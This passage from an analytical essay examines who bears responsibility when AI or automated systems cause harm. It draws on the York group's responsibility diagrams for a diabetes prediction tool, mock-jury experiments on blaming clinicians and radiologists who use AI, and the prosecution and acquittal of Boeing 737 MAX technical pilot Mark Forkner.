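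### The added task and its record

Ryan and colleagues respond by adding a task called "Compensation for bias" to the diagram. They assign it to the AI developer, who didn't cause the bias but has the skills for data imputation (estimating missing values from the values that are present). Assigning the task by ability rather than fault is sensible when the aim is to prevent harm.

The developer can do only part of this job, however. Imputation fills gaps in existing records but doesn't add patients from deprived areas, and it can introduce bias. For an early version of the tool, which predicted high blood pressure, *Predicting Progression of Type 2 Diabetes Using Primary Care Data* (Ozturk, Lawton and colleagues, 2023) replaced each missing value with the average for that variable. In a database dominated by less deprived patients, this average mostly reflects those patients. If their average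 body mass index were 29 and that of the more deprived patients were 33, every missing value would be replaced with about 29.2.

Ryan Conmy and colleagues warned that this kind of averaging could skew the model. They chose to investigate "bag imputation", which uses additional machine learning to predict each missing value. They also noted that no such method can make up for groups of patients who are absent from the data, or correct values that are plausible but wrong.

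So the developer cannot promise to remove the bias. According to Ryan and colleagues, the developer shows due diligence by reducing the risk as far as possible and disclosing what remains. A convincing record of this work would need to include the measured imbalance, the methods the developer tried and the reasons for choosing one. It would also need separate test results for more and less deprived patients, before and after the correction. It should also show who accepted the remaining difference and what the developer told clinicians about it.

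The separate results matter because a single accuracy figure can be very misleading. The combined model that Ozturk and colleagues tested was right in 95.25% of cases. But they also reported Cohen's kappa, which measures how far a model improves on the agreement one would expect by chance:

kappa = (accuracy − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no improvement on chance. The combined model scored 0.22, which implies that about 94% agreement would be expected by chance. One of its components had an accuracy of 95.04% and a kappa of zero, so it did no better than a program that gives every patient the more common label.

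The 20 to 1 imbalance creates a similar problem. In a group of 21 patients, a tool that was right about all 20 less deprived patients and wrong about the one more deprived patient would still be 95.2% accurate. A developer's dated and signed report of this figure would be poor evidence of care.

Record-keeping also needs to continue after the tool enters service. *Physical AI* (2026), which is about AI in robots and other machines, recommends a log that links the model's identity and update history to its perceptions, its decisions and how people intervened. For the diabetes tool, this would mean recording the version, the patient data it received, its prediction and the clinician's decision. An investigator could then tell whether a wrong prediction came from a version trained before the developer corrected for bias. *Physical AI* adds that such logs should not become a means of unrestricted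 surveillance. Clinicians may well worry about this if a hospital can look up every time they disagreed with the tool.

### What the diagrams add to a RACI chart

Many organisations already allocate tasks with a RACI chart, named for the roles responsible, accountable, consulted and informed. *Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents* (2025) describes how to fill one in, with a column for each party and a row for each scenario. In ordinary project management, the rows are usually tasks. Each cell contains the letter for the party's role in that scenario. The organisation then gives each party specific responsibilities based on its role and the scenario's risk.

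For the diabetes tool, the row "prepare the training data" might have an R for the developer, an A for the project manager, a C for a diabetes specialist and an I for the regulator. Even if all of these entries are correct, the team might still overlook the bias. The clinics would probably not appear in the chart, because keeping patient records is not part of the project. The chart also cannot show how a failure in one row affects the next. And an A leaves it unclear whether the project manager has to approve the work, justify it after an accident or pay compensation.

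The York diagrams can show these things because they include resources, AI components and different types of responsibility. They also combine role-based and causal analysis, which *Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents* treats as separate models. The initial model sets out the roles, and the analysed models trace what happens if someone fails to fulfil them.

A RACI chart is quicker to draw up, however, and can be stricter about accountability, because many organisations allow only one A (accountable) in each row and so have to choose someone. The York method accepts an institution, or an unspecified number of people, as the holder of a task. A company could therefore follow it correctly and write its own name beside every task, without solving the problem of many hands. To avoid this, a team could use the diagram to find the tasks that matter for safety, and then require a named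 person for each.

### From blame to answerability

The white paper switched to answerability, which changed the labels for people whose tasks go wrong. Under the 2024 paper's labels, a developer in the diabetes example who did nothing about the biased data was responsible only in the sense of attributability, which need not involve blame, while the clinician would probably be held accountable for the wrong treatment. Ryan and colleagues were partly predicting how other people would react, but their method still gave the harsher label to the clinician, whom it was supposed to protect.

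In the white paper, both are answerable. Ryan and colleagues made this change after talking to safety practitioners and considering how the old terms would fit with a just culture. They take the concept of answerability from the philosopher Angela Smith, among others.

The new label is also better suited to analysis before an accident. At that stage, a team can tell that the developer will have to explain how she dealt with the bias, but not whether she will have a good explanation, such as a lack of usable data or an order from her manager to stop.

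But answerability is so broad that almost everyone in the diabetes example could owe someone an explanation, and the diagram does not rank them. Ryan and colleagues have not yet worked out how much justification one can reasonably demand from someone who contributed only a little. The change of vocabulary also does not stop courts or newspapers from blaming people.

### An argument for leaving some gaps open

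The York group assumes that responsibility gaps should be reduced. Munch, Mainz and Bjerring (2023), in *The Value of Responsibility Gaps in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, argue that such gaps can have some value. They imagine a government that can use either officials or an AI system to decide who receives financial aid. The two are equally accurate and make the same kinds of mistakes, and each mistake deprives someone of money they are owed. An official who makes a mistake is also responsible for wronging the applicant, but if responsibility gaps exist, nobody bears this responsibility when the AI system makes the mistake.

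Munch and colleagues think that being responsible for wrongdoing is bad for a person. It can lead to punishment, blame and a guilty conscience. They also make the more controversial claim that it makes a person's life go worse even if nobody ever finds out. In one of their examples, Anna is in hospital after a fight in which one person attacked and the other acted in self-defence. Anna's parents would hope that she was not the attacker, even if nobody could ever discover the truth.

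One might object that automation also prevents people from being responsible for good decisions. Munch and colleagues reply that avoiding a wrong can matter more than doing right. Even if the two matter equally, whether automation leaves people better off depends on how often they would decide correctly. If a right decision is worth +10 to the person who makes it and a wrong one −10, someone who is right four times out of ten averages −2 per decision, compared with zero under automation.

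They claim only that there is a reason in favour of gaps, which other reasons may outweigh, and they accept that avoiding gaps may be best in most real cases.

Ryan and colleagues mention only two ways responsibility gaps might benefit people, by sparing them unfair blame and hard decisions. Munch and colleagues are mainly concerned with people who really are responsible for a wrong, and they credit the point about hard decisions to another philosopher. The York reply, that unclear responsibility leads to unfair blame and hinders learning, doesn't address the claim that being responsible for wrongdoing is itself bad for a person.

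A better reply uses Munch and colleagues' own distinction between being responsible and being held responsible. Even if nobody is responsible for the diabetes tool's wrong prediction, the patient's family and the hospital may still hold the clinician responsible for following it. Because the clinician still makes the final decision, the gap does not spare her from wrongdoing as full automation might. The assumption of equal accuracy also matters, because if giving the developer the task of correcting for bias prevents some wrong treatments, the benefit to patients probably outweighs the harm to a developer who fails at it.

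Still, the argument shows that giving someone responsibility for a new task also gives them a new way to do wrong. This is easy to justify if the task prevents injuries, but much harder if it only produces another document for the safety case.

### What remains untested

There is little evidence so far of how well the method works in practice. Ryan and colleagues posted the white paper as a preprint in November 2025. They reported positive comments from experts, but wrote that a formal study with safety practitioners, or a trial on a real safety case, would be valuable. Neither appears to have followed by early December 2026.

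The diabetes example is a weak test because the York group was analysing its own tool and already knew about the problem with the data. The safety study had examined it, and the early version of the tool already filled in missing values, so the "added" task was largely work already under way. The diagram showed clearly who held this task and gave a short list of tasks that nobody held. An ordinary HAZOP or a RACI chart might have achieved the same. A fairer test would give one system to two teams, only one of which used the York method, and compare the problems they found and the time they took.

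Such a test should also check whether different teams draw similar diagrams. The York group's two versions of the Tempe model already differ. The 2024 version leaves out Elaine Herzberg, the pedestrian who died. In the white paper she has a causal role, and Ryan and colleagues say that she would have been answerable for her actions if she had survived. They do not yet have criteria for deciding when someone is answerable rather than only a cause. In the 2024 paper, they acknowledged that such judgements "may be highly subjective".

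Ryan and colleagues consider it infeasible to document and connect every decision that could affect safety. Someone has to choose which ones to include, and this is hardest for decisions that look minor at the time. Using averages to fill gaps in a database, for example, could easily seem like a routine technical detail.

That example also shows how hard it is to judge diligence in machine learning. The York group used averages in one 2023 paper and warned in another that year that they could cause bias. A developer who used averages in 2023 could cite the first paper in her defence, and an expert witness could cite the second against her.

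The method may also add to the burden on clinicians. In the 2024 paper, Ryan and colleagues list seven possible failures of the diabetes tool and a response to each. Four of the responses rely at least partly on the clinician's expertise. The clinician may have to question the patient further and study the tool's explanation, which lists the data that most influenced its prediction. This explanation may not help much, because the same factors can have a similar influence on predictions of high and low risk. Ryan and colleagues recognise that the extra work could lengthen consultations and overload clinicians, who might carry more risk than before the tool existed.

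One of these responses could even do harm. When the tool is right and the clinician disagrees, Ryan and colleagues recommend giving priority to clinical expertise, which would mean choosing the wrong treatment.

In the white paper, Ryan and colleagues are more hopeful, arguing that the diagrams would help clinicians understand the risk they are taking on, question predictions for deprived patients and justify their decisions when they disagree with the tool. But knowing that a tool is less reliable for a group of patients does not tell a clinician which predictions are wrong. If she follows a wrong prediction and the patient is harmed, the document that disclosed the lower reliability is also evidence that the developer had warned her.

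## Clinicians who use AI: mock-jury experiments on blame

The doctor in the diabetes example makes the last decision before the patient's heart attack, and her name is in the notes. Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, argue that the law is therefore likely to hold clinicians like her liable, even for mistakes they had little power to prevent. The researchers are based in Bradford and York, and the lead author, a doctor who heads clinical AI at Bradford's hospitals, declares a competing interest as "a potential liability sink".

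### How a recommendation changes the job

In the usual design, software uses a patient's electronic records to make a recommendation, such as starting insulin. The clinician, who has also examined and talked to the patient, either accepts the recommendation or replaces it with her own decision. Lawton and colleagues expect this design to become the norm in Britain. Developers can bring a product to market faster and more cheaply if it supports clinicians than if it diagnoses, and NHS England guidance requires a healthcare professional to make the final decision.

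Although this formally leaves the clinician in charge, Lawton and colleagues argue that in practice her job shrinks to checking the software's answers, which she is badly placed to do. She can't see how the software reached its answer, and she may not know that it is less accurate for patients from some ethnic backgrounds. Its advice may also make her doubt her own judgement when it is right.

A clinician who consults AI takes a legal risk whether she follows its advice or overrides it. If she follows bad advice, she can be sued because she made the final decision. If she overrides good advice, the patient's lawyer can point to the correct answer on her screen. Making up her own mind before consulting the software doesn't solve the problem, because she faces the same choice whenever it disagrees with her. Mondaq's *Doctors bots and the buck* reports a call for law reform in which Medical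 Protection, an organisation that protects doctors and other health professionals, describes the same "bind".

English law makes the clinician easier to sue than the developer. A patient who sues the developer under product liability must identify a defect in software that nobody fully understands. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 appears not to cover software supplied without hardware, and under the Act a defect is judged at the time of supply, so later updates don't count. A negligence claim against the clinician requires less evidence and depends on a finding that she was at fault, even if her employer pays. She can ask the developer to contribute, but she would have to prove that the developer was liable too, and the purchase contract may exclude such a claim. *Accidental injustice* (2024), an article in the same journal, likewise predicts that courts will hold clinicians solely negligent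 for harm caused by software defects.

Lawton and colleagues would rather redesign the software. It could predict how each treatment would affect a patient's blood test results or risk of a heart attack, and leave the clinician and patient to decide together. A more advanced version could discuss the options with both. Lawton and colleagues also want Britain to adapt product liability to software, and they discuss a proposal for clinicians and developers to share the cost of AI-related harm through insurance.

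They concede that a redesign may not remove the clinician's liability, but they think she would accept it more readily for a decision she understood. The York diabetes tool supports this concession, since it recommends no treatment but still leaves the clinician exposed to liability. Changing the law on software would do more than a redesign to change who pays.

### Blame when a person and a machine both fail

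Lawton and colleagues reason from legal rules. Psychologists have tested the related question of whom ordinary people blame when a human and a machine share a task. In an early study, *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018 preprint, published in a journal in 2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues asked people about crashes that killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver who could intervene, and either could be a human or a machine.

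When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed a human and a machine about equally. When the main driver failed to avoid the pedestrian and the second driver failed to step in, participants blamed the human more, mainly because they blamed the machine less when it had a human partner. As main driver, the machine scored 57 on a 100-point blame scale when a human supervised it and 68 when another machine did. These scores covered both the car and the company that made it. A third study, in which the car had to hit either one pedestrian or five, found no such difference.

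The Tempe crash followed the pattern that produced the extra blame. Awad and colleagues feared that juries would therefore be too lenient towards faulty automation. Later results are mixed. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants in an experiment by Franklin and colleagues blamed automated drivers more than human ones in every situation tested.

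However, blaming the AI doesn't necessarily spare the people involved, because a court cannot order software to pay. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans to divide the fault for two accidents involving generative AI, one of which was a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice. About 36% assigned some fault to the AI system. The researchers then explained that the system could not legally bear fault, and asked participants to divide the fault again between the victim, the user and the company that deployed the system.

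In 27% to 73% of these answers, depending on how Nguyen and colleagues calculated the proportion, some of the AI's share moved to the user or the victim. The effect is therefore real, but its size is very uncertain. A clinician who relies on a tool is in the user's position.

### Radiologists who miss what the software found

The most direct evidence about clinicians comes from a randomised study that Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. They recruited 1,334 American adults to act as jurors in a lawsuit against a radiologist. Of these, 652 read about a missed brain bleed and 682 about a missed cancer (AuntMinnie, *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*). In the cancer case, the mistake delayed treatment and the patient died (Brown University, *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*,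 2025).

Each participant read one of five versions of the case. One had no AI. In the other four, the software either missed the abnormality, as the radiologist had, or found it, and some participants also learned the software's error rate. Participants then answered the question "Did the radiologist meet their duty of care to the patient?" (Xi and Shroff, 2025, *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*). Answering no meant siding with the plaintiff.

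| What participants read | Sided with plaintiff, brain bleed | Sided with plaintiff, cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI missed it too, and misses an abnormality in 1% of the scans it clears | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI found it, but 50% of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

When the AI had found the abnormality that the radiologist missed, the share of mock jurors siding with the plaintiff was 17 percentage points higher than without AI in the brain bleed case and 13.5 points higher in the cancer case. Bernstein calls this an "AI penalty". The radiologist gained no comparable benefit when the AI had also missed the abnormality, as the differences from the version without AI were small and could easily be due to chance.

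Telling participants about error rates helped the radiologist a great deal in the brain bleed case. The share siding with the plaintiff fell by 24 points when they learned that half of the alarms were false, and by 16 points when they learned how rarely the software missed a bleed. In the cancer case, the same information lowered that share by only 6 and 7 points. If the five groups were about equal in size, each had about 136 people, too few to distinguish drops of 6 or 7 points from chance. The researchers suggest that participants may have seen the two illnesses and their outcomes as differing in severity.

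Bernstein's explanation for the error-rate effect is that people tend to think of AI as magic, but forgive a radiologist for contradicting it once they know it makes mistakes. The false-alarm figure is an odd defence, though. If half of the alarms are false, a flagged scan has an even chance of showing a bleed, which a careful radiologist would treat as a strong reason to look again. The figure made participants more lenient, although it was not evidence of how carefully the radiologist had read this scan.

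### A reading made before the alarm

In March 2026, several of the same researchers published a follow-up study in *Nature Health* that comes closer to testing a clinician's own record. According to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, all 282 participants read about a brain bleed that the software had flagged and the radiologist had missed. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the software's result. In the other, the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the result, and found no bleed either time.

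AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports that 106 of 142 participants (75%) sided with the plaintiff when there was a single reading. With two readings, 74 of 140 (53%) did. That is close to the 56% in the earlier study's version without AI, so the first reading seems to have roughly cancelled the extra blame associated with AI.

However, the second radiologist had both formed an opinion independently of the software and looked at the scan twice as often. Participants may have rewarded the extra work rather than the independent opinion. A version with two readings after the alarm would have separated these explanations.

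The experiment also didn't vary the documentation of the first reading, which it presented to participants as a fact. A radiologist on trial would want evidence of that reading, such as a time-stamped report saved before the software's result appeared. The study gives hospitals a reason to keep such reports, but it can't show how far jurors would trust them, or how jurors would react to a radiologist who testified to a first reading but had no report of it.

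A saved first reading could also hurt the radiologist. If they spot a bleed, see that the software has found nothing, and change the report, the earlier version would be powerful evidence against them. This could well happen. Bernstein says in AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), an interview about the study, that a mistaken AI can lead radiologists to misread cases they had read correctly without it.

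Reading every scan twice also takes time, and Bernstein leaves each practice to weigh the delay against the lower legal risk. His co-author Grayson Baird, on the other hand, warns that radiologists who are afraid to contradict the software will send more patients for unnecessary follow-up scans and tests.

### Treatment advice and the safest choice

Another group of experiments tested whether following AI advice is as legally risky for a doctor as overriding it. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reported an American study of 2,000 adults. The same researchers and others repeated it on a larger scale in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026), with answers from 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. The German physicians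 matter because German judges rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts.

Participants read about Ella, a patient with ovarian cancer whose chemotherapy dose harmed her. An AI system had recommended either the standard dose or a different one, and her doctor had accepted or rejected the advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

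Americans gave their highest rating to the doctor who accepted advice to give the standard dose (5.45) and their lowest to the one who rejected it (4.74). When the software recommended a non-standard dose, they rated the doctor about the same for accepting the advice (5.16) as for rejecting it (5.03). German physicians were more lenient overall, but they too rated a doctor who accepted standard-dose advice (6.03) higher than one who rejected it (5.31).

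The bind that Lawton and colleagues describe is therefore uneven, since a doctor is most exposed to blame when she departs from both the software and standard care, and least exposed when she follows both. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that the law leaves doctors free to use their judgement when AI recommends something unusual. For the German physicians, that conclusion rests on a small sample, whose answers are compatible with a preference of up to about 0.67 points for accepting non-standard advice, nearly as large as the gap for standard advice.

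Participants mostly leaned towards finding the doctor's decision reasonable. The average scores were all above the midpoint of the scale, even for the doctor who rejected standard advice.

### Which records helped, and in which courts

The experiments give the diligence claim some support, but only for two kinds of information. In the brain bleed case, support for the plaintiff fell by 22 points when participants learned that the radiologist had read the scan before the alarm, and by 16 or 24 points when they learned the AI's error rate. Even when the radiologist had read the scan twice, more than half of the participants sided with the plaintiff.

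A clinician can produce only one of these records herself, because the error rates have to come from the developer or the hospital's own tests. If nobody is assigned to measure them, or nobody passes them on, she loses what may be her most persuasive defence. This is a practical argument for the York proposal, which would assign that task in advance.

The AI's output is itself a record, and in these experiments it was the most damaging one. A complete log like the one *Physical AI* recommends would preserve every alarm that a radiologist dismissed. None of the radiology or chemotherapy studies tested the effect of a written explanation of why the clinician disagreed with the software. None put an engineer or a manager on trial either, so they are weak evidence about the other people the York group hopes to protect.

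Short written cases also leave out most of what happens in a malpractice trial. American jurors hear experts for each side argue over what a careful doctor would have done, and must reach a verdict together. A 22-point shift among people answering alone online could grow or disappear in the jury room. Most malpractice claims settle before then, but the lawyers who negotiate settlements have to guess what a jury would do. Brian Sheppard, a law professor and co-author of the double-reading study, thinks the results could help them decide whether to settle.

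In England, a judge normally decides a negligence claim without a jury. Under the Bolam test, the judge asks whether a responsible body of professionals would have acted in the same way, as Browne Jacobson's *Damned if they do, damned if they don't* explains. A note of the clinician's reasons might carry more weight with a judge than with lay jurors, because expert witnesses could say whether those reasons were sound. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, supports advice that clinicians should record why they accepted or rejected a recommendation, giving a reason other than that the software made it.

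English courts may soon have to decide negligence cases involving AI. The same review cites a September 2026 article by Sokol, who reports that NHS Resolution, the body that handles negligence claims against the health service in England, has received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor. NHS Resolution advises that its indemnity schemes cover clinicians against such claims, subject to the schemes' usual terms. An NHS doctor may therefore have more to fear from the General Medical Council, which can restrict or end a doctor's right to practise, than from a negligence claim. According to Patient Safety Learning, the council received eight complaints about doctors' use of AI in 2025 and six more in the first half of 2026. The council closed six of the 2025 complaints at the first stage and investigated the other two.

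## The Boeing 737 MAX: the prosecution of one technical pilot

The mock jurors judged only clinicians, but a real jury has judged someone on the development side of a safety-critical system. In March 2022, Mark Forkner, formerly chief technical pilot for Boeing's 737 MAX airliner, stood trial in a Texas federal court on charges of deceiving the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. Two of the aircraft had crashed within five months, killing 346 people. Forkner had a clearly defined role, and his messages recorded some of what he knew. The software was conventional and did not learn, but it moved the aircraft's controls without a command from the pilots. Many people had shared the work of designing and approving it.

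### How the software gained authority

The MAX had larger engines than the previous 737, which changed its aerodynamics and made its nose pitch up during a sharp, fast, corkscrew-like turn. Airline pilots would not expect to fly such a turn with passengers, but the FAA could have refused to approve the aircraft if Boeing had not fixed the problem. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down by adjusting the horizontal part of the tail.

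Boeing later agreed to the statement of facts in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021). According to this statement, MCAS could originally activate only in the fast turn, at about 60% to 80% of the speed of sound. Boeing then lowered the bottom of this range to 20%, so that it included takeoff and landing speeds. It also gave MCAS much more power to lower the nose. AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020) reports that Boeing did not submit certification documents to the FAA about these changes.

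MCAS took its input from only one of two sensors that measured the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air. In both crashes, a false reading made it push the nose down repeatedly. The same thing had happened to the first aircraft, operated by the Indonesian airline Lion Air, the day before it crashed. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), an off-duty pilot in the cockpit recognised what was happening, and the crew cut the electrical power to the tail control. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but left out this remedy. A fuller entry might have saved the 189 people on the next flight, whose crew countered MCAS more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea.

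### Where the information stopped

Two FAA groups made separate decisions about the MAX. One decided whether the aircraft was airworthy, and the other, the Aircraft Evaluation Group, decided how much extra training the older 737's pilots needed to fly the MAX. The groups had different staff and managers, and Boeing dealt with them through separate teams. Forkner's team, the technical pilots, had to give the training group all the information relevant to its decision.

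In June 2015, Forkner and other Boeing employees told the training group that MCAS worked only in the fast turn. Boeing later widened the system's speed range. In August 2016, still unaware of the change, the training group provisionally accepted "Level B" training, which a pilot could complete in a few hours on a tablet.

The next table combines Boeing's agreed statement with the findings of the Department of Transportation's inspector general, as reported by Courthouse News.

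| Group | Relevant task | What it knew of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's engineers | Design MCAS | They made the change |
| FAA flight-test staff | Take part in test flights | They knew |
| FAA certification engineers | Check that the aircraft was airworthy | They told the inspector general that they did not know |
| Boeing's technical pilots | Inform the FAA's training group | They learned of it in November 2016, according to prosecutors |
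| FAA training group | Set the level of pilot training | It learned after the first crash |

The technical pilots clearly had a duty to inform the training group, but it is much less clear whose job it was to tell the technical pilots when the software changed. A York diagram could have exposed this gap by showing that their task depended on an up-to-date description of MCAS from the engineers. However, the York guidewords do not include "not communicated", so they might not have prompted the team to look for the gap.

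More senior people were also poorly informed. The House committee's staff found that Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, had approved MCAS without fully understanding it. His role was also clear, but that did not ensure he asked enough questions.

### Employees who approve work for the regulator

The FAA delegates much of the work of examining a new airliner to a unit inside the manufacturer, under a scheme called Organization Designation Authorization. Members of this unit check designs and test results against the regulations, and can approve many of them on the FAA's behalf. They have to apply the FAA's requirements even when this delays the project, although the manufacturer pays their salaries and controls their careers.

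JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists "conflicted representation" among the five main factors the committee identified, along with production pressure and a culture of concealment. The committee also published the results of a survey Boeing conducted in 2016. Of the unit members who responded, 39% perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences for them if they reported it.

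These people had formal roles and real authority, which is more than many AI developers have. The survey suggests that this wasn't enough to make them independent, as Thompson's argument about overseers would predict. The FAA also didn't always supervise their work well. AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021) reports that weaknesses in certification and delegation hindered the FAA's oversight and contributed to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS.

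Forkner faced a conflict like that of an employee with delegated power, although the FAA had kept the decision about pilot training for itself. He had to give the regulator information that could stop Boeing from achieving one of its main commercial goals. Boeing wanted Level B training because it made the MAX more attractive to airlines, and it later estimated that avoiding simulator training had saved it $243.6 million. In a December 2014 email, Forkner predicted that if Boeing lost Level B, the blame would be "thrown squarely on my shoulders". Applying Porter and colleagues' criteria for a well-designed role would have revealed this conflict years before either crash.

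### The messages and the trial

On 15 November 2016, Forkner was flying a MAX simulator when MCAS activated at low speed. He told a colleague about it in an internal chat, adding, "so I basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The colleague replied, "it wasn't a lie, no one told us that was the case".

According to Boeing's agreed statement, Forkner then asked a senior engineer, who confirmed that MCAS could operate outside the fast turn. A week later, Forkner proposed deleting a reference to MCAS from the FAA's draft training report, saying it operated outside normal flight. He repeated the request in January 2017. The report the FAA published in July did not mention MCAS, and neither did the manuals for American airlines.

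A grand jury indicted Forkner in October 2021 on two counts of fraud involving aircraft parts and four of wire fraud, the federal crime of using electronic communications to commit fraud. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Boeing 737 MAX Chief Technical Pilot Indicted for Fraud* states that he was responsible for giving the training group "true, accurate, and complete information". This illustrates the legal risk of the York proposal, because the clear description of his task helped prosecutors explain what he had allegedly failed to do.

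The trial covered only the four wire fraud counts, which together carried up to 80 years in prison. AVweb's *Pilot Acquitted In MAX Case* reports that the defence argued Boeing's engineers had not told Forkner about the change. His lawyers also called him a scapegoat for Boeing and FAA officials who wanted to avoid blame (Koenig, 2022, *Former Boeing test pilot found not guilty of deceiving FAA*). On the fourth day, the jury acquitted him on all four counts. It deliberated for less than two hours, according to CBS News' *Former Boeing test pilot Mark Forkner found not guilty of deceiving FAA*. FLYING reports that one juror saw the affair as more of a "corporate and regulatory failure of communication".

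The chat made it easier for prosecutors to accuse Forkner, because it contained a memorable sentence about lying and gave a date after which he could no longer plausibly claim not to know about the change. But the word "unknowingly" and his colleague's reply also supported his defence that Boeing had kept him uninformed, and both men had written them long before either had a reason to prepare one.

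The acquittal therefore only weakly supports the diligence claim. Forkner's messages were casual remarks, while the York group wants deliberate records of careful work. The charge also required proof that he intended to deceive, so the jury did not have to decide whether he had been careful enough. An email telling the training group that MCAS now worked at low speed would have been a far better record. Unlike documentation alone, it would have fulfilled his duty and might have led the FAA to demand more training.

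Ignorance is also a much better defence in fraud law than in Thompson's account. Prosecutors must prove an intention to deceive, so they can hardly convict someone who never learned of the change. Forkner was vulnerable to prosecution because he had learned of it and put that in writing, while an executive who asked no questions would have left no such evidence.

### How the case against the company ended

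In January 2021, prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States but agreed to defer prosecution. Boeing accepted responsibility for the conduct of its two technical pilots and agreed to pay about $2.5 billion. About 70% of this compensated airlines that had been unable to fly the MAX, 20% went to the victims' families and 10% was a criminal penalty. The agreement described the misconduct as neither widespread nor "facilitated by senior management".

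Boeing's deferred prosecution agreement did not protect any individual from prosecution. Boeing had to give prosecutors documents and information about its current and former employees, and it received partial credit for cooperating, so it benefited from handing over records that could be used against its own staff. This is a serious problem for the claim that records of diligence protect employees, because the employer usually controls those records. It can choose which ones to volunteer, and an employee who has left, as Forkner had, may not be able to consult them until after being charged.

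The jury acquitted Forkner, the only Boeing pilot whom prosecutors charged, even though the company had admitted that its pilots intentionally deceived the FAA.

The case against Boeing continued for several more years:

- **May 2024:** prosecutors said that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up an adequate programme to prevent fraud.
- **December 2024:** Judge Reed O'Connor rejected a deal under which Boeing would have pleaded guilty.
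- **May 2025:** prosecutors agreed to drop the charge. In return, Boeing would pay or invest another $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and improvements to safety and quality, according to Fortune (2025).
- **November 2025:** O'Connor dismissed the case at the government's request.
- **March 2026:** a federal appeals court rejected the families' challenge in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026). It refused to rehear the case in May.

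O'Connor dismissed the charge reluctantly. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), he wrote that the deal failed to secure the accountability needed to keep passengers safe, partly because Boeing could choose its own compliance consultant. But the law did not let him substitute his judgement for the prosecutors'. The government had cited Forkner's acquittal as a sign that Boeing might also win at trial. O'Connor, who had presided over both cases, disagreed, pointing out that Forkner had blamed the company's culture and that the case against Boeing rested on much the same view.

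No Boeing executive appears to have faced criminal charges over the MAX. Dennis Muilenburg, the chief executive at the time of the crashes, paid $1 million in 2022 to settle a civil case brought by the financial regulator, without admitting wrongdoing. That case concerned what he told investors after the crashes, not any decision about MCAS.

The families had more success in civil court. In August 2026, Boeing admitted full responsibility for the Ethiopian Airlines crash (Finn, *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash*, 2026), and a Chicago jury awarded $29 million to the family of one victim (CP24, *U.S. jury awards US$29M damages to Boeing 737 Max victim's family*, 2026). As in the Tesla case, the jury did not have to identify an employee at fault.

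### The incentive to write less

American courts give each side in a civil case broad rights to obtain the other's relevant documents, a process called discovery. English courts have a similar process called disclosure. Confidential communications with a lawyer about legal advice are generally exempt, but an engineer's emails, test notes and risk assessments usually aren't. A company that expects a lawsuit must preserve relevant documents, and a court can penalise it for destroying them, so engineers have a reason not to write down anything that could look bad in court.

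General Motors shows how fear of legal consequences can harm safety work. In 2014, the company recalled millions of cars with an ignition switch that could slip out of position, turning off the engine and disabling the airbags. Anton Valukas, a lawyer who investigated the delay for GM's board, found that some employees took no notes at important safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers did not want any. GM had also trained staff to write "does not perform to design" instead of "defect". Such euphemisms may look better in court, but they make it harder for colleagues to notice that people are in danger.

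The York proposal could strengthen this incentive and so weaken a just culture. If lawyers could read the file, engineers may fill it with bland statements and discuss their real doubts only in conversation, which would leave the file complete but almost useless.

But missing records also carry legal risks. In 2021, a Delaware court allowed shareholders to sue Boeing's directors for failing to monitor the safety of its aircraft. The judge relied on board minutes and other documents that showed little sign of regular discussions about safety before the first crash. The directors' insurers later paid $237.5 million to settle the claim. When the law requires someone to monitor a risk, missing records can be evidence that they didn't. Companies and their directors therefore have more to gain from records than a junior engineer does, as is also the case under Britain's Health and Safety at Work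 Act.

Missing records also make it harder to learn from an accident. In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed the panel to make a repair and had not replaced the bolts that held it, but Boeing had no record of the removal. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy told senators that the missing record complicated the investigation. She also worried that demanding the names of individual workers would discourage others from talking to investigators.

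### Protected reports and independent approval

One response is to protect people who report problems early. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential safety reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and others on the FAA's behalf. The FAA does not use these reports to punish anyone, unless they concern accidents or crimes. That exception is less likely to apply if people report quickly. If Forkner had filed a report on the day of his simulator flight, it would have come before any of the deletions that prosecutors treated as fraud.

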